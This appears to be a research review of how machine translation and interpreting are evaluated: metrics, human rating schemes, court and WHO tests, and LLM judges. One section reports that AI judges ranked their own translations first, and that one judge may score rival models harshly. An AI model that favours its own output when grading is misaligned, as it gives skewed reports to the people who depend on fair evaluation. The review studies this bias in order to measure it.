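LLM judges may become less useful for evaluation, as the older metrics did. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to act as an impartial evaluator and choose the better of two translations. As more developers build such judges into their systems, high marks from a similar judge will become weaker evidence of quality.

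### Results from WMT26

The 2026 contest tested tone more directly. Texts came with instructions that could ask for a formal or informal voice, or for the translation to keep the writer's drawn-out words, slang and excited punctuation. Ignoring an instruction counted as a translation error. The instructions give raters a standard for register that the source text alone may not provide, but they test whether a system can adopt a requested tone more than whether it keeps the speaker's tone without being asked.

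Raters used the side-by-side version of ESA. Kanojia and colleagues analysed the published ratings, which contain 102,060 rated items and 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems. Across the 16 language pairs they examined, translations people wrote from scratch ranked first among 44 entries. Machine translations corrected by people ranked eighth when every passage counted equally, but second when every document did. The rank changed because documents contained different numbers of passages; a spoken clip was one passage, while a software document could have 37.

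The first place for human translators is limited evidence of a reversal from 2025, because human translations were available for only six of the 16 pairs. The averages therefore compare people and machines partly on different texts and languages. Speech and social media remained difficult for machines. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents and 74.7 on those with video or screenshots.

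WMT also tests the metrics by comparing their scores with human scores. *Hy-MT3* reproduces official results for eight translation directions. In the table, "passages" measures how well a metric reproduces human score differences between translations of the same passage, and "systems" measures how well it matches human judgments of which system is better. The maximum for both is 1.

| Metric | Passages | Systems | Average |
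|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as LLM judge | 0.736 | 0.924 | 0.830 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 | 0.746 |
| COMET (2022 version) | 0.610 | 0.862 | 0.736 |
| BLEU (multilingual version) | 0.566 | 0.885 | 0.725 |
| xCOMET | 0.540 | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi (2022 version) | 0.426 | 0.724 | 0.575 |

The LLM judge did best, even without a reference translation. More surprisingly, chrF, which only counts shared characters, had a higher average than the trained metrics. COMET and related metrics may have become less informative because translation systems optimise for them. The trained metrics may also have learned from the cruder mistakes of older systems. The results can't distinguish between these explanations.

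Kanojia and colleagues found a similar weakness in the WMT25 data. Among the translations people rated best, CometKiwi's scores correlated at only 0.07 with the human scores, compared with 0.50 for MetricX. When choosing the better of two translations of the same passage, the metrics agreed with people 56 to 58 per cent of the time. In WMT25's own test of metrics, those with access to a reference were among the best, so the lack of one probably still matters for older kinds of metric.

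Every metric in the table is better at comparing systems than at comparing passages. The metrics are therefore more useful to a hospital choosing a translation tool than to a speaker who wants to know whether one warning was conveyed. Automatic metrics have also proved unreliable on courtroom speech and for judging whether a conversation succeeded.

The WMT26 ratings could still help detect tilt. The published errors have a severity but no category, so bilingual readers would have to go back to the marked words and record whether each error made the message softer or harder. They would find only the changes that the original raters had noticed. Each system has about 11,700 marked errors, and if only 2 per cent of them changed the message in this way, there would be about 230 such cases per system. Around 200 are enough for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a system that softens the message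 in 60 per cent of such cases and hardens it in 40 per cent.

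## Machine interpreters in a mock courtroom and at the World Health Assembly

A machine interpreter turns speech in one language into speech in another, usually within seconds. Commercial systems have mostly used three programs in sequence, one to turn the speech into text, one to translate the text and one to read the translation aloud. If the first program gets a word wrong, the other two pass the mistake on, and nobody can correct it before the audience hears it. The Conference on Machine Translation tests only part of this process, because the systems it tests produce written text even from spoken clips. The University of Surrey has tested complete systems in a mock trial, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has tested them on speeches from its annual assembly.

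### The mock trial and the NTR score

Braun and Singureanu (2026), in *AI, technology and the spoken word*, report on a project to find out whether machines could replace human interpreters in court. Their team staged mock trials in English and Romanian with law students and native speakers. The scripts had an opening, witness examination and closing speeches, and included legal terms, shifts of register and features of natural speech. The system worked only from English into Romanian in simultaneous mode, but in both directions in consecutive mode, where it waited for each speaker to finish. The researchers gave the system 400 general legal terms and some proper names but did not adapt it to the case, so the results show what a court would get with light preparation.

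They scored the output with NTR, which researchers designed for live subtitles in another language. To make such subtitles, a person listens to a programme and speaks a translation into speech-recognition software. Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker (2017), in *Quality assessment in interlingual live subtitling*, give the formula:

Accuracy = (N − T − R) / N × 100

N is the number of words in the subtitles, T is the points lost to translation errors, and R is the points lost to speech recognition errors. A minor error, which leaves the meaning mostly intact, takes off 0.25 points. A major error, which loses the content of a phrase or sentence, takes off 0.5. A critical error takes off 1 because it creates a false meaning that fits the context, such as a spending cut of 50 per cent instead of 15. The largest penalty is therefore for the errors an audience is least likely to notice. Subtitles need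 a score of at least 98 per cent to pass.

A machine interpreter works without a human intermediary. Surrey's results have no category for recognition errors, so any words the machine recognized incorrectly were presumably counted as translation errors.

### How one sentence lost 4.5 points

Braun and Singureanu analyze a sentence about the burden of proof in a theft case. In English, the defendant is "presumed innocent unless and until the evidence satisfies you" that he took the property dishonestly and meant to keep it. The raters found seven errors in the simultaneous interpretation into Romanian.

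| English | What the Romanian means | Type of error | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| presumed innocent | considered not guilty | Critical: may sound like a statement of fact | 1 |
| the evidence satisfies you | the evidence pleases you | Critical: replaces a legal test with personal satisfaction | 1 |
| you (the court) | you (one person, informal) | Critical: no longer addresses the court as the decision-maker | 1 |
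| property | a word that suggests land | Major: wrong legal term | 0.5 |
| unless and until | than and until | Major: ungrammatical, so the condition is unclear | 0.5 |
| appropriated | a verb form that does not exist | Minor: grammar | 0.25 |
| deprive the owner of it | deprive the owner | Minor: omission | 0.25 |

The total is 4.5 points. The Romanian sentence has 31 words, so it scores (31 − 4.5) / 31, or about 85 per cent, even though a listener could not learn from it what the prosecution has to prove. If it appeared in an otherwise perfect speech of 225 words, which would last less than two minutes at the pace of the mock trial, the speech would score 98 per cent and pass. For such cases, Romero-Fresco and Pöchhacker let an overall written assessment overrule the score, but a table of results usually shows only the score.

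The deduction for the informal "you" is debatable. The 2017 model classes register errors as errors of form, which are never critical, so the deduction would be at most 0.5 and the total would fall to 4. The Surrey raters treated it as an error of content because the Romanian no longer makes clear that the court decides. That is reasonable, but another rater could see only a lapse in politeness. In either case, NTR records a change that back-translation into English would hide.

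### What the machine lost

The next table gives the points lost per 100 words in each part of the Surrey test. The accuracy score is 100 minus the total.

| Mode and direction | Omissions | Substitutions | Additions | Correctness | Style and register | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous, English to Romanian | 0.18 | 4.19 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 1.11 | 6.37 | 93.63% |
| Consecutive, English to Romanian | 3.77 | 2.86 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 8.86 | 91.14% |
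| Consecutive, Romanian to English | 7.55 | 3.54 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 12.38 | 87.62% |

In simultaneous mode, the machine left out almost nothing but often said the wrong thing. In consecutive mode, it lost points mostly through omissions, especially when interpreting into English, as it would for a Romanian witness in an English-speaking court. Each error deducts at most one point, so losing 7.55 points to omissions means at least seven omissions per 100 words. Mock jurors judge witnesses by small details such as hedges, so a witness whose answers were cut this much could easily seem evasive. The two modes are hard to compare because the simultaneous material seems to have been speeches and the consecutive material questions and answers.

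Braun and Singureanu compare these scores with a range of 97.93 to 98.24 per cent for professional conference interpreters, from research by Eloy Rodríguez González. *The use of automatic speech recognition in remote simultaneous interpreting* (Rodríguez González, 2023) appears to describe the same project, an experiment with 29 participants on whether a live automatic transcript helps interpreters who work remotely. Those interpreters worked on different speeches, were not in a courtroom, and may have had a transcript to read. Different raters probably scored them. But their speeches were fast and dense, which would have made their task harder.

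The comparison is therefore loose, but the gap is larger than it looks in percentages. The professionals lost about two points per 100 words, while the machine lost between six and 12, or three to seven times as many. Differences in speeches and raters might explain some of that gap, but probably not most of it. The professionals' scores also fell on both sides of the 98 per cent pass mark, so a mark designed for subtitles may be too strict for interpreting. A better comparison would have human interpreters work on the same mock trial, and the Surrey project's design includes such simulations.

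### When permission becomes possibility

The Surrey team also scored the renditions with automatic metrics, including COMET, which predicts the rating a person would give. The table shows the COMET scores for six things said to the Romanian speaker, on a scale where 100 is best.

| English | What the Romanian means | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Thank you. You may read it. | Thank you. Maybe you read it. | 92 |
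| What did the officer say or do when you woke up? | When did you wake up? | 76 |
| How did you come to be in possession of the bag? | (unintelligible) | 43 |
| Can you tell the court whether you have children? | Children. | 40 |
| Where had you been earlier that day? | (no output) | 36 |
| What did you do before picking up the clothes? | (unintelligible) | 28 |

The English word "may" can express permission or possibility, and the machine translated it in the wrong sense. The lawyer gave the witness permission to read a document, but the witness heard a guess about whether he or she was reading it. The error changes the force of the whole utterance, yet the rendition received the highest score in the table, well above the average of 80.7 for the simultaneous renditions.

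The mistranslated question about the officer may do more damage. The lawyer asked what a police officer said or did, but a witness who hears "When did you wake up?" will probably answer with a time, which the lawyer could take as a refusal to answer. This rendition's COMET score was 76, above the average of 69.1 for consecutive output into Romanian. Complete silence, which is at least obvious to everyone in the room, also scored higher than one of the unintelligible answers.

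COMET's average scores (80.7, 69.1 and 63.0) did put the three parts of the test in the same order as NTR. With only three parts, they would agree by chance one time in six, but the result fits the finding at WMT26 that metrics are better at comparing systems than at comparing passages.

Metrics made for written translation also suit interpreting poorly because good interpreters deliberately depart from the wording. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule of thumb that a consecutive interpreter should take about 75 per cent of the speaker's time. An interpreter who does this by cutting repetition will match a full written translation less closely than a machine that translates every word. A metric that rewards matching words can therefore rank the machine higher even if the audience understands the interpreter better.

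Language models might be able to judge interpreting more flexibly. In *Speech-to-speech assessment vs text-based assessment of simultaneous interpreting*, Wang and Wang compared automatic scores with the marks two experienced interpreters gave students for accuracy and completeness. The best single score, from GPT-3.5, had a correlation of 0.66 with the human marks. But there were only 12 recordings, so the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.14 and 0.90.

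Korybski, Broś and Szupica-Pyrzanowska (2026), in *Comparing Human and AI-Assisted Evaluation of Interpreting Performance*, used ChatGPT-4o to look for omissions in human interpretations of English speeches into Polish. Its first attempts matched the human NTR raters well. When the researchers moved on to 40 texts, it found on average only 35 to 48 per cent of the errors the raters had marked, depending on the speech. The two human raters agreed well with each other on which errors were present, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and extra errors) of 0.86 out of 1. In one case an interpreter had replaced type 2 diabetes with a vague "risk group", and ChatGPT described the health risk as correctly stated. Newer models may well do better, as an LLM judge did at WMT26.

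### Ninety renditions at the World Health Assembly

The WHO's interpreters tested AI interpreting because departments with little money wanted to know whether it could keep their meetings multilingual. WHO's *Report on WORDLY AI Interpretation* (2025) covers the Wordly system in the organisation's six official languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. The interpreters took 18 speeches from the World Health Assembly of May 2024, three in each language, and had Wordly interpret each one into the other five. They chose speeches with difficulties such as strong accents, figures, acronyms, cultural references and fast delivery. They told Wordly the speaker's language for 12 of the speeches and had it detect the language for the other six.

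WHO interpreters and translators graded the results with help from one current and one former interpreting teacher from the University of Geneva. They divided each rendition into segments of one or two sentences and gave each segment 1 for good, 0.5 for poor or 0 for unacceptable. They expressed the average as a percentage, and 75 per cent was a pass. They graded content and considered delivery only if it affected the meaning.

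Graders also listed every reputational risk, meaning anything that could expose the speaker to ridicule, harm the image of the speaker's country or of the WHO, cause a diplomatic incident or disrupt the meeting. A rendition with even one such risk failed.

Wordly's average was 46 per cent, with individual renditions ranging from 5 to 83 per cent. It averaged 48 per cent when it was given the source language and 40 per cent when it was not. Only one of the 90 renditions, Australia's speech interpreted into French, reached the pass mark, with 83 per cent. But graders found a reputational risk in that one too, so under the WHO's rule none of the 90 passed. Braun and Singureanu's summary describes the 90 as segments, but the WHO's own results show that they were complete renditions of 18 speeches, each interpreted into five languages.

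The risk rule complements the average grade because an average can hide serious errors. A rendition could reach 75 per cent with a quarter of its segments unacceptable, provided the rest were good. An average near 50 per cent could mean that every segment was poor, or that half were good and half were useless. The risk rule flags a sentence that would embarrass a minister even if everything around it is correct. Graders counted 228 such risks in about four hours of output, or nearly one a minute. Renditions into English had the highest average grade (51 per cent) but also the most risks (46), so a higher average did not mean fewer risks.

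One Arabic rendition turned Brunei Darussalam into "the brunette Russel". Spain's speaker said that Hamas had carried out terrorist attacks, but the Arabic audio replaced "Hamas" with a meaningless word and the transcript replaced it with the United States. The speaker from Bangladesh closed with "Joy Bangla", a national slogan, which Wordly translated as if it were the name of the person chairing the meeting. In languages that mark gender, it then referred to him as a woman.

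A less obvious error turned a fall in maternal mortality "by about 70%" into a fall "to about 70%" in French and Russian. A fall by 70% leaves about 30% of the earlier deaths, so the French and Russian versions more than doubled the number remaining. Listeners would have no reason to question the mistake, because a fall to 70% also sounds like good news.

The WHO found the voice so monotonous that it was hard to follow for more than a few minutes. Its full list of criteria covers whether the audience can hear the emotion and the stressed words, and several of the chosen speakers used pauses and volume well. But delivery barely affected the grade, so the interpretation could leave out all of these features without being marked down. The delay sometimes exceeded 32 seconds, compared with no more than five for most human interpreters, and Wordly did not always interpret the last sentences.

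The test has some weaknesses. The graders included interpreters judging a possible replacement for their own profession, and they knew that the output came from a machine. Five of the 90 renditions were of a Chinese speech, and for these the graders judged only whether the output made sense by itself, without checking it against the source. More importantly, nobody graded human interpreters by the same rules. Some professionals would fail too, because one awkward moment is enough to fail a rendition. The WHO concluded that AI interpreting was unfit for meetings with outsiders. It allowed AI interpreting in internal meetings but recommended having staff present who understood the languages, a safeguard most speakers don't have.

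### Accredited interpreters, students and machines

An experiment at the University of Warsaw provides the direct comparison missing from the other two tests. For *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026) organised a live event in June 2025 with an introduction in Polish, a 40-minute lecture in English about Japan, and audience questions. Two EU-accredited interpreters, two final-year master's students and two commercial machine systems all interpreted the event. Two evaluators then counted errors in three samples totalling 2,073 words of the original speech.

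| Interpreter | Errors | Errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited interpreters | 11 | 0.5 |
| Students | 27 | 1.3 |
| Machine 1 | 53 | 2.6 |
| Machine 2 | 51 | 2.5 |

The machines made nearly five times as many errors as the accredited interpreters and about twice as many as the students. These rates are not comparable with Surrey's because the Warsaw evaluators did not weight errors by severity. Weighting would probably have widened the gap, since a larger share of the machines' errors distorted the meaning. The study covered only one event and two people in each human group, but the groups ranked in the same order in all three samples.

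One passage shows why spontaneous speech is hard for machines to interpret. The lecturer began a quotation wrongly, said "sorry" and corrected herself, saying that the United States had claimed that the Pacific was "our ocean". One machine produced only the Polish word for "one". The other produced "America is sorry", followed by a request that the audience go around the Pacific. The accredited interpreters left out the false start and gave the corrected quotation.

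NTR calls this kind of improvement an "effective edition" and deducts no points for it. Korybski and colleagues found ten times as many effective editions from the human interpreters as from the machines. Such edits help everybody at a lecture. In court, however, an interpreter who tidies up a witness's false starts makes the witness sound more certain, which Hale would count as tampering with the evidence. Because the same edit can be good interpreting for one principal and a distortion for another, an NTR rater needs to know the purpose of the event before judging it.

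### Fantinuoli's "accuracy illusion"

Machines have done much better on some benchmarks. Sperber and colleagues at Apple cite one study in which machines beat human interpreters on common translation metrics and another that reported parity. They infer that people still prefer human interpreters mainly because of things the benchmarks leave out. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, similarly argues that a system can look accurate but fail to support a conversation, which he calls an "accuracy illusion".

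Fantinuoli imagines a business meeting in which the machine interpreter gets every figure and name right. But it is two turns behind, it cannot identify what "this proposal" refers to, and it flattens the cues that show whether a decision is tentative or final. People interrupt each other, go back over old points and eventually switch to English. Comparing the transcript with the source sentence by sentence would miss much of this, because the text does not show the delay and "this proposal" is a correct translation of the words.

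The argument is convincing about what the metrics leave out, but it explains less convincingly why machines have disappointed their users. In the Surrey, WHO and Warsaw tests, the machines got the content wrong, often badly. Fantinuoli cites the Warsaw paper as evidence that users find machine interpreting inferior, but that paper's detailed results are error counts. Some of the apparent parity may come from metrics that reward literal translation and give "Maybe you read it" a score of 92. If so, measuring accuracy better would reduce the apparent parity even before anyone measured interaction.

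Fantinuoli prefers to give people a task, such as agreeing on a price, and test whether they can complete it through the machine. Such tests are expensive and hard to standardise, so Fantinuoli also suggests measuring narrower things, such as how often people have to repair a misunderstanding and whether the register suits the situation. Medical consultations and conferences would need different priorities.

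A task can also go smoothly when the interpreter weakens one speaker's message. Fantinuoli lists diplomatically moderating hostile remarks among the skills of human interpreters, as long as the speaker's intent is preserved. If a machine turns a trade union's demand into a polite request, the meeting may stay calmer and end sooner, but the union loses the pressure it meant to apply. A test of successful interaction could still reward the machine for this. A task-based test protects the speaker only if it records whether each side got its message across, as well as whether they reached an agreement.

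### Are the results already out of date?

Customers may no longer use the systems in these tests. The WHO's report dates from 2025 and the Warsaw experiment from June 2025. Braun and Singureanu presented their results in April 2026 but name neither the system nor the date of the test. None of the three tests covers a system from late 2026, and language models have improved greatly since. Korybski and colleagues make the same point about their own work, warning that performance can change within months and that every comparison needs a date.

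The error rates are therefore a poor guide to how well machines would interpret in a court or at a conference in December 2026. A model that uses the whole speech as context should rarely turn a lecturer's "sorry" into an apology by America. It is less clear how far newer models have solved delay, overlapping speakers and the choice between formal and informal "you", which depend on more than knowledge of the two languages. At WMT26, speech was still among the harder material for machines to translate.

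Better systems do not fix the flaws in the scoring methods. A passage can still pass NTR with its most important sentence ruined, and a 75 per cent pass mark still allows unacceptable segments. Better systems also need longer tests. If a new system produced one reputational risk an hour instead of nearly one a minute, about 95 per cent of renditions would contain none, because a typical WHO speech lasts less than three minutes. The full set of 90 would contain about four risks, too few to show whether the remaining errors fall more heavily on some languages or speakers.

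The WHO intended its test as a baseline for later ones, and repeating it with the same 18 speeches would show how much the technology has improved. But the recordings have been public since 2024, so a newer model may have been trained on them. A repeat should include new speeches of similar difficulty, mix in recordings of human interpreters, and keep the graders from knowing which renditions came from a machine. Graders might recognize some machine renditions by their synthetic voices, but when they are judging only the content, another speaker could read transcripts of both kinds aloud.

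## Checklists for intent, tone and social fit in translated conversation

The WHO graded its machine interpreter almost entirely on content. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) score tone and social fit separately. They check each translated message against a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a request still works as a request and whether the speaker addresses an elder properly.

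### From a film subtitle to a score

The messages are lines of dialogue from OpenSubtitles, a public collection of film and television subtitles. Haznitrama and Oh, of KAIST in South Korea, chose lines in Arabic, Bengali, Indonesian and Korean with features that linguists consider hard to translate. They paired each language with each of the others in both directions, which gave 5,624 scenarios after they removed offensive lines. The description of who was talking to whom, and why, came from the surrounding dialogue.

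Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then wrote about 16 questions (criteria) for each scenario, in three layers:

- Semantic questions ask whether the facts, names and quantities are right.
- Pragmatic questions ask whether the line keeps its force and tone and sounds natural.
- Cultural-social questions ask about register, honorifics (forms that show respect for rank or age) and whether the wording would embarrass either person.

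An AI interpreter translates the line, and a small language model plays the recipient and replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads the original, the translation and the reply, and answers each question. The score for a scenario is:

Score = criteria met / all criteria for that scenario

The pass rate is the average score over all 5,624 scenarios.

In one scenario, an Indonesian speaker tells Zhiya that we cannot change the past. Google Translate's Korean version kept the content but used the formal verb ending of news bulletins and official announcements. CometKiwi gave it 0.895, which put it in the top quarter of translations. The translation met only 2 of its 23 criteria, a score of 0.09, because it sounded cold when the speaker needed to sound warm.

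A single verb ending can cause failures on many overlapping questions, so the translation with that score did not necessarily have 21 separate faults. An average scenario has about three semantic questions, six pragmatic ones and seven cultural-social ones, so content accounts for only 18 per cent of the marks. Suppose the checklist for the landlord's message to Ms Novak had 16 questions. A translation with the wrong day might fail one and score 0.94, while one that called her *du* might fail five and score 0.69, although the wrong day would do more harm. MQM and NTR avoid this problem by weighting errors for severity. Without such weights, separate scores for the three layers are more informative than one pass rate.

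### The decline from content to social fit

Haznitrama and Oh tested seven language models and three programs built only for translation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an overall pass rate of 90 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for Flash Lite, a cheaper Gemini model, and 44 per cent for Tiny Aya, a small open model. All ten systems did best on the semantic layer, worse on the pragmatic layer and worst on the cultural-social layer. The table shows the average percentage of criteria the ten systems met, with similar questions grouped together.

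| Translation into | Semantic | Pragmatic | Cultural-social |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian | 84% | 75% | 66% |
| Bengali | 85% | 72% | 68% |
| Korean | 83% | 67% | 56% |
| Arabic | 70% | 57% | 51% |

Translations into Arabic were particularly weak on casual speech. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro translated a chat between Korean friends into formal Modern Standard Arabic, the same fault that severely lowered several systems' scores in Egyptian Arabic at WMT25. It also used masculine grammar for a female speaker. Two LLM judges that imitate MQM raters found no errors in this translation.

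Such cases weaken the link between the checklist and standard metrics. Across the output of all ten systems, the rank correlation with the checklist score was 0.32 for CometKiwi and 0.53 for the best of three LLM-based metrics. For each of the two strongest systems alone, the correlations were close to zero. Depending on the metric, 10.3 to 12.2 per cent of the Gemini 3.1 Pro translations in the metric's top quarter scored 0.6 or lower on the checklist. In the bottom quarter, 62.0 to 69.6 per cent scored 0.9 or higher.

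Some of this weakening is expected. A metric can easily tell a garbled translation from a good one, but it has less variation to predict when nearly all the translations are good. This explanation doesn't help speakers whose messages are among the one in nine top-rated translations that do badly on the checklist. A near-zero correlation could also mean that the checklist scores are unreliable, so what we can conclude from it depends heavily on the judge's reliability.

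### Four tests of the judge

Haznitrama and Oh ran four tests on each of the three models they considered as judges: Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

1. Missing evidence. The researchers removed the text that a question depends on, to see whether the judge would still answer yes. All three models passed.
2. Reworded questions. The wording changed but the meaning did not. Gemini changed 2.2 per cent of its answers, DeepSeek 2.7 per cent and GPT-5.4 3.0 per cent.
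3. Reversed answers. A question such as "Does the translation sound respectful?" might become "Does the translation fail to sound respectful?", so that the correct answer changes from yes to no. Gemini's accuracy fell by 6.1 points, GPT-5.4's by 23.7 and DeepSeek's by 58, from 96.6 to 38.6 per cent.
4. Planted faults. The researchers changed a translation so that it broke one requirement. GPT-5.4 caught 90 per cent of these faults, and the other two caught 81 per cent.

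DeepSeek did worse than chance on the reversed questions. It seems to have been agreeing with the questions more than checking them, and since yes always means success in the original checklists, such a judge would overrate every interpreter. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. It therefore scores each model by whichever is lower, its accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes or its accuracy on those whose correct answer is no. An average could hide the bias. DeepSeek's two results here average 68 per cent, which looks mediocre but usable.

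Gemini became the main judge, partly because the reversal affected it least. But it missed 19 per cent of the planted faults, nearly twice as many as GPT-5.4, and it missed more in the cultural-social layer than in the semantic one. GPT-5.4 might be the better choice for a speaker who mainly worries about undetected faults, especially if it answered every question in both forms and a person reviewed any contradictions.

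### What the human raters could not see

Eleven native speakers of the target languages answered the same kinds of questions about a sample of translations. Gemini agreed with 75.4 per cent of their answers, and kappa was 0.403. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 59 per cent agreement, because most answers were yes. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes the same effect in safety testing, where judges that nearly always answer "safe" appear to agree well. But people did not agree with each other much more often. In the three languages with published figures, two human raters gave the same answer 69 to 77 per cent of the time.

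More seriously, the human raters did not see the source, because Haznitrama and Oh could not find enough people who knew both languages in every pair. Someone who reads only the Korean translation can tell whether it is polite, but not whether it matches how polite the speaker was. Depending on the language, 18 to 43 per cent of the question types required knowledge of the source. The human ratings therefore support Gemini's judgement of whether a translation suits the listener and the situation, but provide much less support for its judgement of whether the translation represents the speaker.

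This also makes the decline across the layers harder to interpret. When Haznitrama and Oh adjusted the scores to match the human answers, pass rates rose by 12 to 19 points in Bengali, Indonesian and Korean, with larger rises for tone and social fit than for content. Gemini may have been too strict about tone, in which case the true decline is smaller. Or the raters may have been too lenient because they could not see what the translation had lost. Using bilingual raters for even one language pair could settle which explanation is right.

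The reliability of LLM judges also varies by language. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a study of five judges in 25 languages in which kappa averaged about 0.3 and was lower for languages with little training data. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists an earlier test in which GPT-4's agreement with people was especially low for Bengali. Gemini's agreement with the raters was 72.5 per cent in Bengali and 69.6 per cent in Indonesian, so newer models may be better at judging Bengali.

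Where grammar marks politeness, a simple rule can help check it. *LoCar* (2026), a test of voice assistants for cars, found that LLM judges confused two polite Korean styles that differ in their verb endings. Adding a program that checked the endings raised agreement with people from 0.69 to 0.94. A similar rule could catch *du* in a German message that needs *Sie*, but verb endings don't mark warmth or sarcasm, so this kind of check wouldn't cover them.

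### One model as examiner, judge and contestant

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the checklists, judged the translations and was also one of the interpreters being tested. To check for favouritism, Haznitrama and Oh had two other models, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, score some of the same translations. Gemini scored its own translations 0.3 points higher than Grok did and 2.4 points lower than DeepSeek did, and they conclude that it did not favour itself.

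Their other results make this less certain. On translations by two weaker models, Flash Lite and Qwen3.5 Flash, Gemini's scores were 10 to 22 points below those of the other judges. A judge that scores its own translations normally but other models' translations harshly still gives itself an advantage. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Flash Lite by only 13 points, so a different judge might have found a much smaller lead. However, Gemini may simply detect faults that the other judges miss, and DeepSeek's tendency to answer yes would also raise its scores for weak translations. The published comparison cannot separate these explanations.

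It also leaves out the possibility that Gemini, as examiner, writes questions that suit its own way of translating. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write a translation test and judge the results. Each model ranked itself first, and the bias was larger when a model did both jobs than when it only wrote the test. Those models invented the texts to translate, in languages such as Bemba and Aymara. Haznitrama and Oh probably avoided part of the problem by taking their lines from existing subtitles.

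How a model writes the questions can affect scores more than which system translates. Haznitrama and Oh also tested six-turn conversations, for which Gemini wrote the questions by a different procedure. In a small trial of five conversations per system, the opening lines scored 22 to 24 points higher under that procedure than the original one. The leading models' pass rates of 92 to 94 per cent in conversation therefore don't show that they interpret conversations better than single lines.

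### What instructions to the interpreter change

The ten systems were also given different information. The language models received a description of the situation and notes on the two cultures, while the three translation programs received only the line itself. Google Translate's input therefore didn't include the fact that Zhiya needed comforting. Its low score fairly reflects what users of the app would get, but doesn't show how much of the problem came from the program and how much from the missing context.

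To measure the effect of instructions, Haznitrama and Oh gave seven language models four different briefs on about 1,090 hard scenarios.

| Brief | What it tells the interpreter | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Translate literally and do not adapt tone or register | 36.4% |
| Direct with context | The same, with a description of the conversation | 40.3% |
| Specification-aware | Consider purpose and audience, and match the speaker's register as closely as the language permits | 49.0% |
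| Cultural-context | Translate liberally and adjust the tone to the target culture, with notes on both languages | 51.3% |

The total gain of 14.9 points probably overstates how much instructions would help an ordinary user. The direct brief forbids the interpreter to adapt tone, but the checklist tests whether the tone fits, so a plain request for a translation might have scored higher than 36.4 per cent. Gemini also used the cultural notes when it wrote the checklists, so interpreters with the last brief had read some of the material the checklists were based on.

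Most of the gain came with the specification-aware brief, under which the interpreter may make some cultural adjustments but must keep the speaker's register. Switching from that brief to one that puts the audience's norms first added only 2.3 points on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 11 points from the switch, whereas Flash Lite lost nine. Flash Lite's result is hard to interpret because the researchers had chosen some of the hard scenarios from its earlier failures.

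### A separate score for tone

In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) take the desired tone from an instruction given with the text, such as "Translate as a casual, sarcastic message between female friends". Each translation from English gets two scores out of 100, one for preserving the meaning and one for adaptedness, their term for how well it fits the instruction.

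Native speakers, one per language, scored 160 translations in each of five languages for meaning and adaptedness. The two scores had a correlation of 0.86, but they differed by more than 20 points for 12 per cent of the translations and 21 per cent of those from conversations. The Khmer rater gave one translation 100 for meaning and 50 for adaptedness, and commented, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh". A single score of 75 would have suggested a few small errors in the content.

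For models with at least 12 billion parameters, instructions raised adaptedness by about 10 points and the meaning score by 2.6, according to an LLM judge. The effect on adaptedness was much larger for conversation than for how-to texts, which offer fewer chances to get the tone wrong.

The judge always saw the instruction, even when the translator had not. For one model, Merx and colleagues repeated the meaning scoring with the instruction hidden from the judge, and the gains turned into losses. In French, a rise of 2.4 points became a fall of 2.3, and in Khmer a rise of 1.2 became a fall of 3.4. Merx and colleagues suggest that a judge that cannot see why the wording changed treats the changes as departures from the source. A judge that does see the instruction may also fail to penalize real departures. They have no human ratings made without the instruction, so they cannot say which set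 of scores is more accurate.

One of their examples could support either view. The source is "I am glad that you agree", and the instruction asks for sarcasm between friends. The model wrote *Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement*. This has the informal *tu* and a lighter tone, but *finalement* suggests that the friend took a while to agree. A speaker who asked for sarcasm might be delighted with that, but if they knew no French, they would not find out that the message now contains a small reproach.

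Speakers do not need to know the grammar of the other language to give useful instructions. In a separate test in eight languages, Merx and colleagues either told a model to use a formal or informal register or only described the social situation. Where human-marked phrases allowed a check, the model chose the right form 95 per cent of the time when told the register and 93 per cent when given the description. The 93 per cent was measured after they replaced one scenario, a public forum for strangers, which had failed because German and Spanish speakers are often informal there. On this evidence, a landlord could write "I hardly know this tenant" and expect the German translation to use the formal *Sie*.

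If nobody supplies an instruction, a model can write one from the surrounding text. Instructions written this way gave 71 to 80 per cent of the improvement in adaptedness that the curated instructions gave. This is convenient, but the intermediary then decides what the principal wants.

### Ratings from people who know the source language

*VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests implied meaning in messages written in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Four models translated the messages into English, producing 416 translations in all. For each language, one native speaker who could read the original rated the translations from 1 to 5. A 5 means the translation keeps the intent, including tone and cultural nuance. A 3 means it keeps the core intent but loses the nuance, and a 1 means it is misleading or empty.

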